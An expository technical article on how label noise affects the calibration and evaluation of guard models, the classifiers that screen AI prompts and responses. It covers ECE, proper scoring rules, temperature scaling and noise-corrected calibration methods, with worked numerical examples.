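# Label noise and calibration in classifiers that screen AI outputs

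## Screening classifiers, their labels and what calibration means

A guard model is a classifier that screens prompts to an AI model, and the model's responses, for unsafe content. Developers place it between the main model and the user, where it estimates the probability that each text breaks a written policy. They train guard models on examples that people or other models have labeled safe or unsafe, and test them on other examples labeled the same way. Some of these labels are wrong, and some are for texts on which careful readers disagree. The labels shape the probabilities that the classifier learns to give, and they are also the standard for checking those probabilities later.

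### From a text to a decision

In prompt classification, a guard model reads the user's message alone. In response classification, it reads what the AI model wrote, usually together with the prompt. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual sequence in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The classifier first gives a binary verdict. If the verdict is unsafe, the classifier picks a category of harm from a fixed list, and the surrounding system rejects the user's query or blocks the response. Many guard models are themselves language models that developers have fine-tuned for the task. Their probability that a text is unsafe comes from the relative weight they put on answer words such as "safe" and "unsafe".

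The unsafe score is the probability that the classifier gives to the class "unsafe", whichever class it chose. An operator sets thresholds that turn this score into an action. For example, a system might block every text that scores above 0.9, pass every text below 0.3 and send the rest to a human reviewer. Two rates measure the system's errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe texts that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe texts that it does not flag. In *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for content moderators, Hu (2026) writes that false alarms silence users and overwhelm the reviewers, while misses defeat the purpose of moderation.

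An operator can set a threshold by trial and error without calibrated scores, but calibration also makes it possible to estimate the classifier's errors. If scores are calibrated, so that nine in ten texts with an unsafe score of 0.9 are unsafe, then on average no more than a tenth of the texts blocked above 0.9 are safe, and the sum of the scores of all passed texts estimates how many unsafe texts reached users. Neither inference holds if the scores are inflated.

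### Where the labels come from, and how they go wrong

Crowd workers, trained experts and language models all supply labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025), a thesis mainly about medical images, describes how labels from different sources can go wrong. Non-experts hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, cost less, but their labels can be unreliable. Physicians disagree about the same image, and software that extracts labels from written radiology reports adds more errors. Safety data also mixes sources, with human ratings on some items and language models now doing part of the labelling and checking. Hu, for instance, had two language models re-label 150 items as an audit.

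People use the word "noise" for at least four different things here, and the remedies differ.

A slip is a misreading or a wrong click. It has no pattern, and a second annotator will usually catch it. A systematic error recurs in the same kind of case, as when annotators mark every mention of a drug as unsafe even though the policy allows medical information about drugs. Collecting more labels from the same people will not help, because a majority vote preserves a mistake that the majority makes.

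Labels that were correct under their creators' policy can also become wrong when someone else reuses them, because safety datasets differ in what they count as unsafe. Liu and colleagues compared guard models only on the binary question of whether content was safe or unsafe because the lists of harms varied too much. Hu combined seven datasets, including one that labels whether an action is immoral and another that labels whether a statement about a social group is toxic, and kept each dataset's labels without adapting them to a single policy. One of the guard models Hu tested, ShieldGemma, has a policy that covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harms in a dataset with fourteen types. Much of the apparent error in such a test may be a difference in policy.

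The last case is the contested label, on which careful annotators disagree, so no single answer is plainly right. The fullest record of such an item is the share of annotators who would give each answer, which a single voted label discards. Dataset builders sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out items with middling ratings. One of Hu's sources rates toxicity from 1 to 5, and the benchmark counts 1 and 2 as safe, counts 4 and 5 as unsafe and excludes the 3s. This makes the test cleaner, but probably also easier than screening real traffic.

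From here on, label noise means labels that differ from the label the stated policy requires. This includes slips, systematic errors, and labels made for one policy but applied to another. Contested labels do not count as noise, because the policy leaves the correct answer open.

Theorists describe label noise by what its rate depends on. Symmetric noise, or uniform noise, affects every item with the same probability. Penso gives two versions of the definition. In one, a label has probability ε of being replaced by a random draw from all the classes, and in the other the draw leaves out the correct class. With two classes, a label flips with probability ε/2 under the first version and ε under the second, so a "20% noise" experiment can have either 10% or 20% wrong labels.

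With class-conditional label noise, the error rate depends only on a text's true class. For a guard model, the two rates are the share of unsafe texts marked safe and the share of safe texts marked unsafe. How often a given label is wrong also depends heavily on the balance between the classes. If 100 of 1,000 texts are unsafe, and annotators mark 20% of the unsafe texts safe and 2% of the safe texts unsafe, they will mislabel 20 unsafe texts and 18 safe ones. Of the 98 texts labeled unsafe, 18 are safe, which is nearly a fifth. About 2% of the 902 texts labeled safe are unsafe.

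With instance-dependent noise, the rate of labeling errors varies with the text. Annotators mislabel sarcasm, fiction and coded language more often than plain threats. This kind of noise is surely the closest to how annotators behave, and the hardest to correct, because a small table of error rates can't describe it. Systematic errors and policy mismatches are mostly of this kind, since both cluster in particular kinds of text.

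### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the texts that receive an unsafe score of 0.7, about 70% should be unsafe. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, write the condition for a binary classifier f as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where X is the input and Y is 1 for the positive class and 0 otherwise.

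Much of the machine-learning literature uses a slightly different definition of calibration, which goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). It concerns confidence, the probability that a classifier assigns to the class it predicts. If the classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. With two classes, confidence is the larger of the unsafe score and one minus the unsafe score, so it never falls below 0.5. A classifier is overconfident if its mean confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

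To draw a reliability diagram, the analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, computes the accuracy in each bin and plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many items each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a bin of three texts looks as important as a bin of three thousand.

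Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number and does weight the bins by size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of items, M the number of bins, B_m the set of items in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin.

Suppose a guard model classifies 1,000 texts. On 800 of them, its mean confidence is 0.98 and its accuracy is 0.90. On the other 200, its mean confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.65. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.08 and 0.05. ECE weights each gap by its share of the texts, which gives 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.074.

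ECE takes absolute values, so it does not show the direction of the error. The signed confidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy over all items, does, and is worth reporting alongside ECE. In the example it is 0.924 − 0.850 = 0.074, the same as ECE, because both bins are overconfident. If accuracy in the second bin were 0.75, ECE would still be 0.074, but the signed gap would drop to 0.054, because underconfidence in that bin would offset some of the overconfidence in the other.

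### How ECE can mislead

A guard model can have a low ECE on confidence even if its unsafe scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives 900 texts an unsafe score of 0.10 and passes them, and gives 100 texts a score of 0.90 and flags them. Its confidence is 0.90 every time. If 36 of the passed texts are unsafe and 64 of the flagged texts are safe, it makes 100 errors in 1,000 texts. Its accuracy is therefore 0.90, which matches its confidence in the only occupied bin, so ECE is zero. Yet only 36% of the flagged texts are unsafe, where a score of 0.90 should mean 90%, and 4% of the passed texts are unsafe, where a score of 0.10 should mean 10%. ECE on the unsafe score is 0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.108. ECE on confidence misses this because it pools flagged and passed texts, and their calibration errors cancel. ECE on the unsafe score is more useful for screening, where safe texts normally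 far outnumber unsafe ones and a flag has consequences.

A classifier's calibration error can differ greatly between harmful and benign items. Hu reports an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones for one general-purpose model. Splitting by true class is a crude check, though, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier shows gaps within each class. If we select only harmful texts, 100% of those that scored 0.7 are harmful, rather than 70%.

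*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that binning can also hide errors of opposite sign, because they cancel within a bin. Finer bins reduce this problem, but each holds fewer items, so chance affects its observed accuracy more. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has confidence 0.9 on every item, the observed accuracy in a bin of 20 items will miss 0.9 by about 0.05 on average by chance, and ECE counts every such miss as calibration error. With 2,000 items in the bin, the average miss is about 0.005.

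Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulation. They generated data from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier, drew samples of 200 items and computed ECE with the customary 15 bins of equal width. Across a million repetitions, the ECE was systematically large even though the model had no calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to show that a repair worked. Bins with equal numbers of items were less biased than bins of equal width. Choosing a repair method by the usual ECE gave the best one for only three of ten image classifiers, while choosing by the paper's own variant, which adapts the number of bins to the data, gave the best one for seven.

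How much the number of bins matters seems to depend on the data. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that classify image regions, going from 20 to 50 bins barely changed ECE for most methods and left their ranking stable. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), where language models stated their confidence as numbers, ECE for GPT-5.2 on a standard knowledge test showed a relative difference of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The stated confidences clustered on values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary moved many items at once. Guard models look more like the second case, because their scores often cluster near the extremes. Even so, Hu got the same ordering of models from equal-width and equal-size bins on a pooled set of about 1,400 items, so the choice between them may not change the ranking when the test set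 is reasonably large.

Estimating calibration error also has a limit that no binning scheme removes. Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier result showing that if a classifier's scores cover some interval, then for any method of estimating its squared calibration error, there is a data distribution on which the average estimate is off by a fixed amount, however large the sample. The true frequency could jump up and down between neighbouring scores, and no sample would reveal it. Such jumps are unlikely in practice, and Chatterjee and Barber's alternative estimator, rankECE, relies on this. It sorts the items by score, subtracts each item's score from its label, multiplies each difference by its neighbour's and averages the products. The products tend to cancel where the scores are right, but they add up where the scores in a region are all too high, because neighbouring differences then tend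 to have the same sign. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and, given at least four items, is zero only for a perfectly calibrated classifier, whereas binned ECE can be zero for a miscalibrated one.

### Scoring rules that reward true probabilities

Two other measures, the Brier score and log loss, evaluate each prediction separately and need no bins. Lower values are better for both. The Brier score is the mean of (s − y)², where s is the unsafe score and y is 1 for a text labelled unsafe and 0 for one labelled safe. Log loss, also known as cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is the mean of −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled class.

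Both are proper scoring rules, which means that nobody can lower the expected penalty by stating anything other than the true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. If a text is unsafe with probability q and the classifier states s, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-s)^2+(1-q)s^2=(s-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The classifier cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only at s = q. For log loss the expected penalty is −q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s), which is also lowest at s = q. Absolute error lacks this property. With q = 0.7, the expected absolute error is 0.42 at s = 0.7 but only 0.30 at s = 1, so the rule favours exaggerated scores. The expected Brier penalty is lower at s = 0.7, where it is 0.21, than at s = 1, where it is 0.30.

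In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) give a more practical reason to trust these rules. They build a proper scoring rule from the losses that result when a rational user makes decisions with the stated probabilities. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest expected loss blocks every text with an unsafe score above 0.2. Bad probabilities lead to decisions to block or pass texts that result in higher losses.

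The Brier score and log loss penalise confident mistakes very differently. If a classifier gives an unsafe score of 0.999 to a text labelled safe, the penalty is almost 1 under the Brier score, where the maximum is 1, and 6.9 under log loss, which has no maximum. The penalty is the same even if the label is wrong and the text is unsafe. Under a proper scoring rule, the expected penalty is lowest when the score equals the probability that the text is labelled unsafe, which can differ from the probability that it is unsafe when labels are noisy.

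### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were mostly not well calibrated, even though most neural classifiers learn by minimising log loss, which rewards calibrated probabilities. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one of their runs on an image dataset, the network's probabilities got worse while its decisions improved. Log loss on the test data rose over a stretch of training in which the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

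Their remedy, temperature scaling, is applied after the model is trained. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number, T, before this conversion. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on a held-out set of labelled examples, the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a statistical test that David Cox proposed in 1958.

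For two classes, dividing the logits by T takes the T-th root of the odds. A confidence of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1; with T = 2, the odds become 7 to 1 and the confidence 0.875. In the earlier example with 1,000 texts, if every item's confidence equaled its bin's mean, the best T would be about 1.76. It would lower 0.98 to about 0.90 and 0.70 to about 0.62, and ECE would fall from 0.074 to about 0.008. A single T cannot close both gaps between confidence and accuracy, and the smaller group ends up slightly underconfident.

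Guo and colleagues report that this simple method reduced ECE on real data from 6.6% to 1.8% for a classifier of film reviews and from 8.0% to 4.1% for one of newsgroup posts. It made no useful difference on a news dataset where ECE was already below 1%.

Since T is positive, the class with the largest logit before scaling also has the largest after it, so the classifier's own choice between safe and unsafe does not change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. But an operator who blocks texts at a fixed score has to adjust that threshold after scaling. With a threshold of 0.9, a text that scored 0.98 before scaling with T = 2 now scores 0.875 and passes.

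Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier makes no errors on the calibration set, log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so minimizing it leads to complete certainty. The absence of errors most likely means that the calibration set is too small, in which case temperature scaling makes overconfidence worse. They suggest forbidding any T below 1. Wrong labels in the calibration set also affect the choice of T, because every disagreement with a label is counted as an error by the classifier.

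### Calibration is not ranking

A classifier ranks well if unsafe texts tend to score above safe ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Squaring every score doesn't change the ranking but ruins the calibration, so a classifier can rank well and still be poorly calibrated.

Ferrer and Ramos give the extreme case of a classifier that always returns the base rate, which is perfectly calibrated and useless. If 10% of texts are unsafe, it gives every text 0.10, so its ECE on the unsafe score is zero, but it cannot tell any text from any other. A classifier that gives every unsafe text 0.99 and every safe text 0.30 has a much worse ECE of 0.271, yet any threshold between the two values separates the classes without error. The second classifier has the better Brier score (0.081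 against 0.090, where lower is better) because the expected value of a proper scoring rule splits into a calibration term and a discrimination term. The discrimination term measures how much the scores reveal about the class.

From this Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should not be used to judge a finished classifier and are useful only for diagnosis during development, when someone can still add a correction step such as temperature scaling. This seems right for choosing between two guard models, and Hu's results support it. Among the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, the one with the lowest ECE also missed the most harmful items, 54% of them. The argument is weaker where an operator must apply a fixed threshold to the scores without correcting them. Ferrer and Ramos also assume that miscalibration is easy to repair, but the quality of the repair depends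 on the quality of the labels in the calibration set.

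## Theory: what wrong labels do to a probability score

Suppose annotators label 2% of safe texts unsafe and 10% of unsafe texts safe, and a developer trains a guard model on these labels. However much data the developer collects, the model with the lowest log loss gives the probability that an annotator would label a text unsafe. If the noise is class-conditional, meaning the error rates depend only on whether a text is safe or unsafe, this probability equals 0.02 + 0.88p, where p is the probability that the text is unsafe.

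### What a perfectly fitted classifier outputs

Let q be the probability that a text is unsafe under the policy, given what the classifier can read. q can be strictly between 0 and 1 because the right label may depend on context missing from the text. Let a be the share of safe texts that annotators label unsafe, and b the share of unsafe texts that they label safe.

A text can receive the label "unsafe" in two ways. Either it is unsafe and the annotator is right, which has probability q(1 − b), or it is safe and the annotator is wrong, which has probability (1 − q)a. The probability s of the label "unsafe" is the sum:

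$$s=(1-b)\,q+a\,(1-q)=a+(1-a-b)\,q$$

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) uses this relation inside a proof. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) states it as a separate result. Both papers assume that a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, safe and unsafe texts are equally likely to be labelled "unsafe", so the labels carry no information.

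With a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, the relation becomes s = 0.02 + 0.88q. A text that is certainly safe scores 0.02, one that is certainly unsafe scores 0.90, and one with even odds scores 0.46. The score equals the true probability only at q = a/(a + b), which is about 0.17 here. The noise raises scores below that point and lowers them above it.

This classifier is perfectly calibrated to its labels. Of the texts that score 0.46, annotators label 46% unsafe, but 50% are actually unsafe. A test with labels from the same annotators doesn't detect this error.

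The distortion matters most for high thresholds. An operator who blocks only texts that score above 0.9 would block nothing, because no score exceeds 0.90. To block texts whose true probability is above 0.9, the operator has to set the threshold at 0.812. A threshold of 0.2 only has to drop to 0.196. The threshold for choosing the more likely class moves from 0.5 to (1 + a − b)/2, which is 0.46 here and would be 0.5 if the two error rates were equal.

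The ranking of texts does not change, because s rises whenever q rises. A developer who only wants to sort texts for human review can therefore get the right order by training on labels with class-conditional noise, given enough data.

This assumes that the classifier's scores match the long-run frequency of the labels. Guo and colleagues found that large networks were overconfident, which works against the squeeze, so a real guard model could end up underconfident or overconfident. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports experiments in which training on corrupted labels left every classifier underconfident, though the temperatures were also fitted on corrupted labels.

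### When unsafe texts are rare

Seemingly small error rates greatly distort the labels when few texts are unsafe. If 100 of 10,000 texts (1%) are unsafe and a and b stay the same, annotators correctly label 90 of the unsafe texts but also label 198 of the 9,900 safe texts unsafe. Only 31% of the 288 texts labeled unsafe are actually unsafe. The prevalence of unsafe texts calculated from the labels is 2.9%, nearly three times the true figure.

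Almost all of this effect comes from a, the rate at which annotators label safe texts unsafe. If annotators never missed an unsafe text, the share of correct "unsafe" labels would rise only to 34%. If they instead halved their errors on safe texts, it would rise to 48%. Errors on safe texts are also easier to find. Annotators would catch all 198 by carefully rereading the 288 texts labelled unsafe, but to find the ten unsafe texts labelled safe, they would have to search through 9,712.

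Such labels make good classifiers look bad. A classifier that flagged exactly the 100 unsafe texts would match 90 of the 288 "unsafe" labels, for an apparent miss rate of 69%. The area under the ROC curve suffers as well. Menon and colleagues show that the measured area is a shrunken version of the true one:

$$\text{measured AUC}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha+\beta)+(1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true AUC}$$

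Here α is the share of texts labelled unsafe that are safe, and β is the share of texts labelled safe that are unsafe. In the example α is 0.69 and β is 0.001, so a classifier with a true area of 0.95 has a measured area of 0.64. The better of two classifiers still scores higher on average, which is why Menon and colleagues describe the measure as immune to corruption. But the gap between the two scores shrinks to less than a third of its true size, and may no longer be detectable with a small test set.

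Wrong labels also distort estimates of how many unsafe texts reach users. If the 9,900 safe texts are all plainly safe, a perfectly fitted classifier scores each 0.02. An operator who passes them and adds up their scores would conclude that 198 unsafe texts had reached users, when none had.

In a dataset with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, the same annotators would be right about 98% of their "unsafe" labels. Dataset builders can get much of that benefit by adding likely unsafe texts before labelling, but the share of unsafe texts then differs from that in live traffic.

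### Recovering the true probability

Rearranging the relation gives the true probability from the score:

$$q=\frac{s-a}{1-a-b}$$

A score of 0.46 becomes 0.5 and a score of 0.90 becomes 1. A real classifier will sometimes score below a or above 1 − b, and the formula then returns a value below 0 or above 1, which the analyst has to clip. Dividing by 1 − a − b also magnifies any error in the score, by a factor of 1.14 in this example and 5 if both error rates are 0.4. Natarajan and colleagues build the same inversion into the training loss instead of applying it to finished scores.

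The formula requires both error rates, and at low prevalence the value of a must be very accurate. In the example with 1% unsafe texts, the average score is 0.0288. A developer who believes a is 0.01 when it is 0.02 would estimate the prevalence as (0.0288 − 0.01)/0.89, or 2.1%, about twice the true value. A developer who believes a is 0.03 would get a negative estimate.

The noisy labels alone are not enough to estimate the two error rates. If 2.9% of the labels are "unsafe", a prevalence of 1% with the error rates above fits them as well as a prevalence of 2.9% with no errors. Scores that never exceed 0.90 may come from mislabelled unsafe texts or from texts that are hard to judge. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises earlier proofs that identifying the noise from corrupted labels requires some restrictive condition.

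Menon and colleagues propose such a condition, weak separability, which holds when some texts are certainly safe and some are certainly unsafe. The lowest score of a perfectly fitted classifier is then a, and the highest is 1 − b. In the example, the scores would range from 0.02 to 0.90, so the analyst could infer that a = 0.02 and b = 0.10 and compute the prevalence as (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88, which is 1%.

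The condition is plausible for screening, since a recipe for soup is certainly safe and some requests are certainly unsafe. A perfect fit is harder to achieve. Menon and colleagues point out that a model that is too simple can give scores near 1 whatever the noise, which would lead the analyst to conclude that b is close to zero. An overconfident neural network would presumably do the same. Menon and colleagues recommend using a flexible model, measuring the range on fresh texts, and replacing the extremes, which outliers can distort, with the 1st and 99th percentiles. But when only 1% of texts are unsafe, the 99th percentile falls at the border between the classes and could badly understate the maximum.

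They tested the method by flipping labels in standard datasets, including a collection of spam and ordinary email. With 10% of labels flipped in one class and 20% in the other, classifiers misclassified 7.51% of clean test emails when they used the estimated rates and 7.48% when they used the true rates, compared with 6.52% when trained on clean labels. With 20% and 40% flipped, the errors were 10.8% with the estimated rates and 10.3% with the true ones. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than recovering probabilities. The best cut-off for a decision depends only on the difference between a and b, so errors in the two estimates can cancel, whereas the inversion formula requires each rate separately.

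Careful relabelling of a random sample avoids the assumption about extremes. In a sample of 1,000 texts with 1% unsafe, an expert would find about 20 mislabelled safe texts, enough for a rough estimate of a. The sample would contain only about ten unsafe texts, so the estimate of b might depend on a single error.

Repeated labels are another way to determine annotators' error rates. One annotator per text is generally not enough, but *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* proves that two can be if the analyst also splits the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. In each group, the analyst counts how often each annotator chooses "unsafe" and how often both do. These six shares determine six unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the prevalence in each group. The proof requires that the annotators do better than chance and err independently given the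 true class, that their error rates are the same in both groups, and that the groups differ in prevalence.

### When the error rate depends on the text

The derivation used the same a and b for every text. Under instance-dependent noise, each text x has its own rates:

$$s(x)=a(x)+\bigl(1-a(x)-b(x)\bigr)\,q(x)$$

Suppose annotators wrongly label 60% of harmless questions about drug doses as unsafe, but their average error rate on safe texts is still 2% because such questions are uncommon. A perfectly fitted classifier gives a harmless dose question a score of 0.60. Correcting that score with the average error rates gives (0.60 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.66, although the question's true probability of being unsafe is zero. An ambiguous threat with a true probability of 0.66 and average error rates also scores 0.60.

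These two texts have the same score, so no function of the score, including the inversion formula and temperature scaling, can correct both probabilities. The ranking is also wrong, because the harmless dose question now ranks above a threat that has a 50% chance of being unsafe and scores 0.46.

A weaker guarantee survives if each text's error rate e(x) is the same whether the text is safe or unsafe, and stays below one half. In that case

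$$s(x)-\tfrac{1}{2}=\bigl(1-2e(x)\bigr)\bigl(q(x)-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigr),$$

so the score lies on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability, and the default decision remains right. The probability itself is still wrong by an unknown amount. The dose questions fall outside even this guarantee, because annotators who follow a mistaken rule err in one direction.

An analyst can estimate separate labelling error rates for drug questions, fiction, threats and other topics, then use them to undo the effect of wrong labels on the scores within each topic. This works to the extent that the topics capture the differences in error rates, and it needs a carefully relabelled sample for each topic.

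### Noise in the test labels

Wrong labels also distort the measurement of a classifier that is itself well calibrated. Suppose each test label is flipped at random with probability e. With two classes, the classifier's verdict matches the recorded label if both are right or both are wrong. If its true accuracy is A, its measured accuracy is

$$\tilde A=(1-e)A+e(1-A)=e+(1-2e)A.$$

When a calibrated guard model's confidence is 0.95, it is right about 95% of the time. With a label error rate of e = 0.10, its measured accuracy is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.86, so it appears 9 points overconfident.

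For any calibrated classifier with confidence c, the false gap is e(2c − 1). The gap is zero at confidence 0.5 and approaches e as confidence approaches 1, so it is largest for models that are nearly always confident and correct. Even with e = 0.02, a calibrated model at confidence 0.99 appears about 2 points overconfident. A small reported ECE may therefore come entirely from label noise. Collecting more test texts reduces the estimate's variance but not its bias, and a majority vote does not generally remove the bias either.

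Unequal error rates in the labels make correct high scores look too high and correct low scores look too low. If 2% of safe texts are labeled unsafe (a = 0.02) and 10% of unsafe texts are labeled safe (b = 0.10), a group of texts with a correct unsafe score of 0.90 has 81% "unsafe" labels, and a group with a correct score of 0.01 has 2.9%.

This bias can make a miscalibrated model score better than a well-calibrated one. With e = 0.10, a model with 95% true accuracy and a confidence of 0.86 appears perfectly calibrated, although it is 9 points underconfident. Temperature scaling on such labels would make a well-calibrated model with the same accuracy equally underconfident, lowering its confidence from 0.95 to 0.86 with a temperature of about 1.62.

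Penso observed the same effect in networks that classify medical images. As he corrupted more of the calibration labels, the temperature chosen by ordinary temperature scaling rose roughly linearly.

### Noise-corrected calibration error

If the noise rate is known, the analyst can undo the bias. Confidence does not depend on labels, so only the accuracy in each bin needs correcting. With two classes and random flips, the corrected accuracy is (Ã − e)/(1 − 2e). In the example, this is (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.95, the true accuracy.

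Penso generalises this to k classes, where a mislabelled item receives each of the other classes with equal probability. A wrong prediction then matches a wrong label only by coincidence, and the corrected accuracy in bin i is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{\tilde A_i-\varepsilon/(k-1)}{1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon/(k-1)},$$

where ε is the share of wrong labels. He sorts the items into bins of equal size by confidence, corrects the accuracy in each bin, clips it to the range from 0 to 1 and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence. Nobody has to find out which labels are wrong, since the method uses only their average rate. A noise-corrected version of temperature scaling chooses the temperature that makes this measure smallest.

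Penso tested the method on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and images of colon tissue. In the main experiment he trained networks on clean labels, corrupted 20% of the calibration labels and gave the method the true noise rate. The table shows the calibration error, in percent, on clean test labels for one of the three network designs, using bins of equal size.

| Images | No scaling | Ordinary scaling, noisy labels | Corrected scaling, noisy labels | Ordinary scaling, clean labels |
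|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Skin lesions | 3.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 13.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

On all three datasets, ordinary temperature scaling with noisy labels was worse than no scaling. The corrected version came close to the results with clean labels. On the colon images, it also beat ordinary scaling across a wide range of wrong guesses about the noise rate.

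The results were mixed when the noise rates had to be estimated from noisy training data. On the colon images with 20% noise, corrected scaling still had an error of only 2.6%, compared with 12.3% for ordinary scaling. On the chest X-rays with 5% noise, its error was 12.8%, compared with 5.9% for ordinary scaling, although it would have been 4.3% with the true noise rates. More than 60% of those X-rays belong to a single class, "no finding", and Penso knows of no reliable way to estimate the noise when classes are so unbalanced. Screening data is also unbalanced, usually more so, so developers of guard models should probably measure the noise rates by relabelling rather than infer them.

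For class-conditional noise, Penso applies the same idea to a table of predicted classes against labels in each bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* gives a more direct version for two classes, which corrects the labels and compares them with the unsafe score. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, the label "unsafe" changes from 1 to 0.98/0.88, about 1.11, and the label "safe" changes from 0 to −0.02/0.88, about −0.02. Neither number is a valid probability, but the average of the corrected labels over many texts is right. If 81.2% of the texts in a bin have the label "unsafe", the corrected average is 0.90. The rest of the calculation is ordinary ECE.

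The paper bounds the error of this estimate by three terms, which depend on bin width, sample size and the error in the noise rates. Label noise multiplies the sampling term by 1/(1 − a − b). With 10,000 texts, 15 bins and these error rates, the sampling term alone is about 0.06 at 95% probability, which is more than the ECE of many classifiers. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical errors should be smaller. A mistake of 0.01 in either noise rate adds at most about 0.011 to the error.

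### Recalibrating without knowing the noise rate

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCal*, try to avoid estimating the noise. They start from isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, which replaces the scores with the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the original score rises. Their version gives less weight to a calibration item when the classifier confidently contradicts the item's label. The weight never drops below 0.05, because the item may be correctly labelled but hard to classify.

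They corrupted the labels of nine small tabular datasets and used the corrupted labels both to train random forests and to recalibrate them. Against clean test labels, the average ECE was 0.188 before recalibration, 0.147 after ordinary isotonic regression and 0.113 after the weighted version. Ordinary isotonic regression on clean calibration labels lowered it to 0.057. The difference between 0.147 and 0.057 measures how much the noisy calibration labels raised the ECE, because the classifiers and the recalibration method were the same.

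At moderate noise, with 10% of labels corrupted, the weighting reduced ECE from 0.158 to 0.053, but with 40% corrupted it raised ECE from 0.185 to 0.198. It worked much better when the errors were symmetric than when annotators mostly missed positive cases. With missed positives, ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.146, but log loss rose from 0.428 to 0.450. Such errors make positives look rarer than they are, and weighting individual items only partly corrects that. Liu, Lyu and colleagues therefore add a safeguard that gradually returns to the original scores once the classifier's predictions differ from more than about 29% of the labels. The safeguard reduced log loss under missed positives to 0.410.

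### Errors that the classifier and the labels share

Both kinds of correction assume that label errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* states the formal condition that, for a given true class, the chance of a wrong label does not vary with the score. Penso makes a similar assumption about the classifier's predictions. These assumptions can fail when the same annotators label a guard model's training and test sets, because the model can learn their mistakes and repeat them on the test set.

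Let m be the share of test texts that the classifier gets wrong, e the share with wrong labels and j the share where both are wrong. With two classes, two wrong answers agree, so the measured accuracy is

$$\tilde A=1-m-e+2j.$$

If the errors are independent, j equals em, and this reduces to the formula for random flips. If the classifier repeats more than half of the label errors (j > e/2), its accuracy measured on the noisy test set exceeds its true accuracy.

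If a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of 1,000 texts and is wrong on 150, its true accuracy is 0.85 and it is 10 points overconfident. Suppose the labels are wrong on 100 of those 150 texts, perhaps harmless questions about drug doses, and the classifier makes the same mistakes. It then disagrees with the labels only on its 50 other errors, so its measured accuracy is 0.95, equal to its confidence, and its ECE is zero. If the same number of label errors had been independent of the classifier's errors, its measured accuracy would have been 0.78 and it would have appeared 17 points overconfident.

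Correcting for noise makes the calibration estimate worse here. An analyst who knows that 10% of the labels are wrong, and assumes that the errors are random, computes (0.95 − 0.10)/0.80 = 1.06 and clips it to 1. The classifier then appears underconfident by 5 percentage points. Giving less weight to labels that the classifier disagrees with does not help either, because wrong labels that it agrees with keep their full weight.

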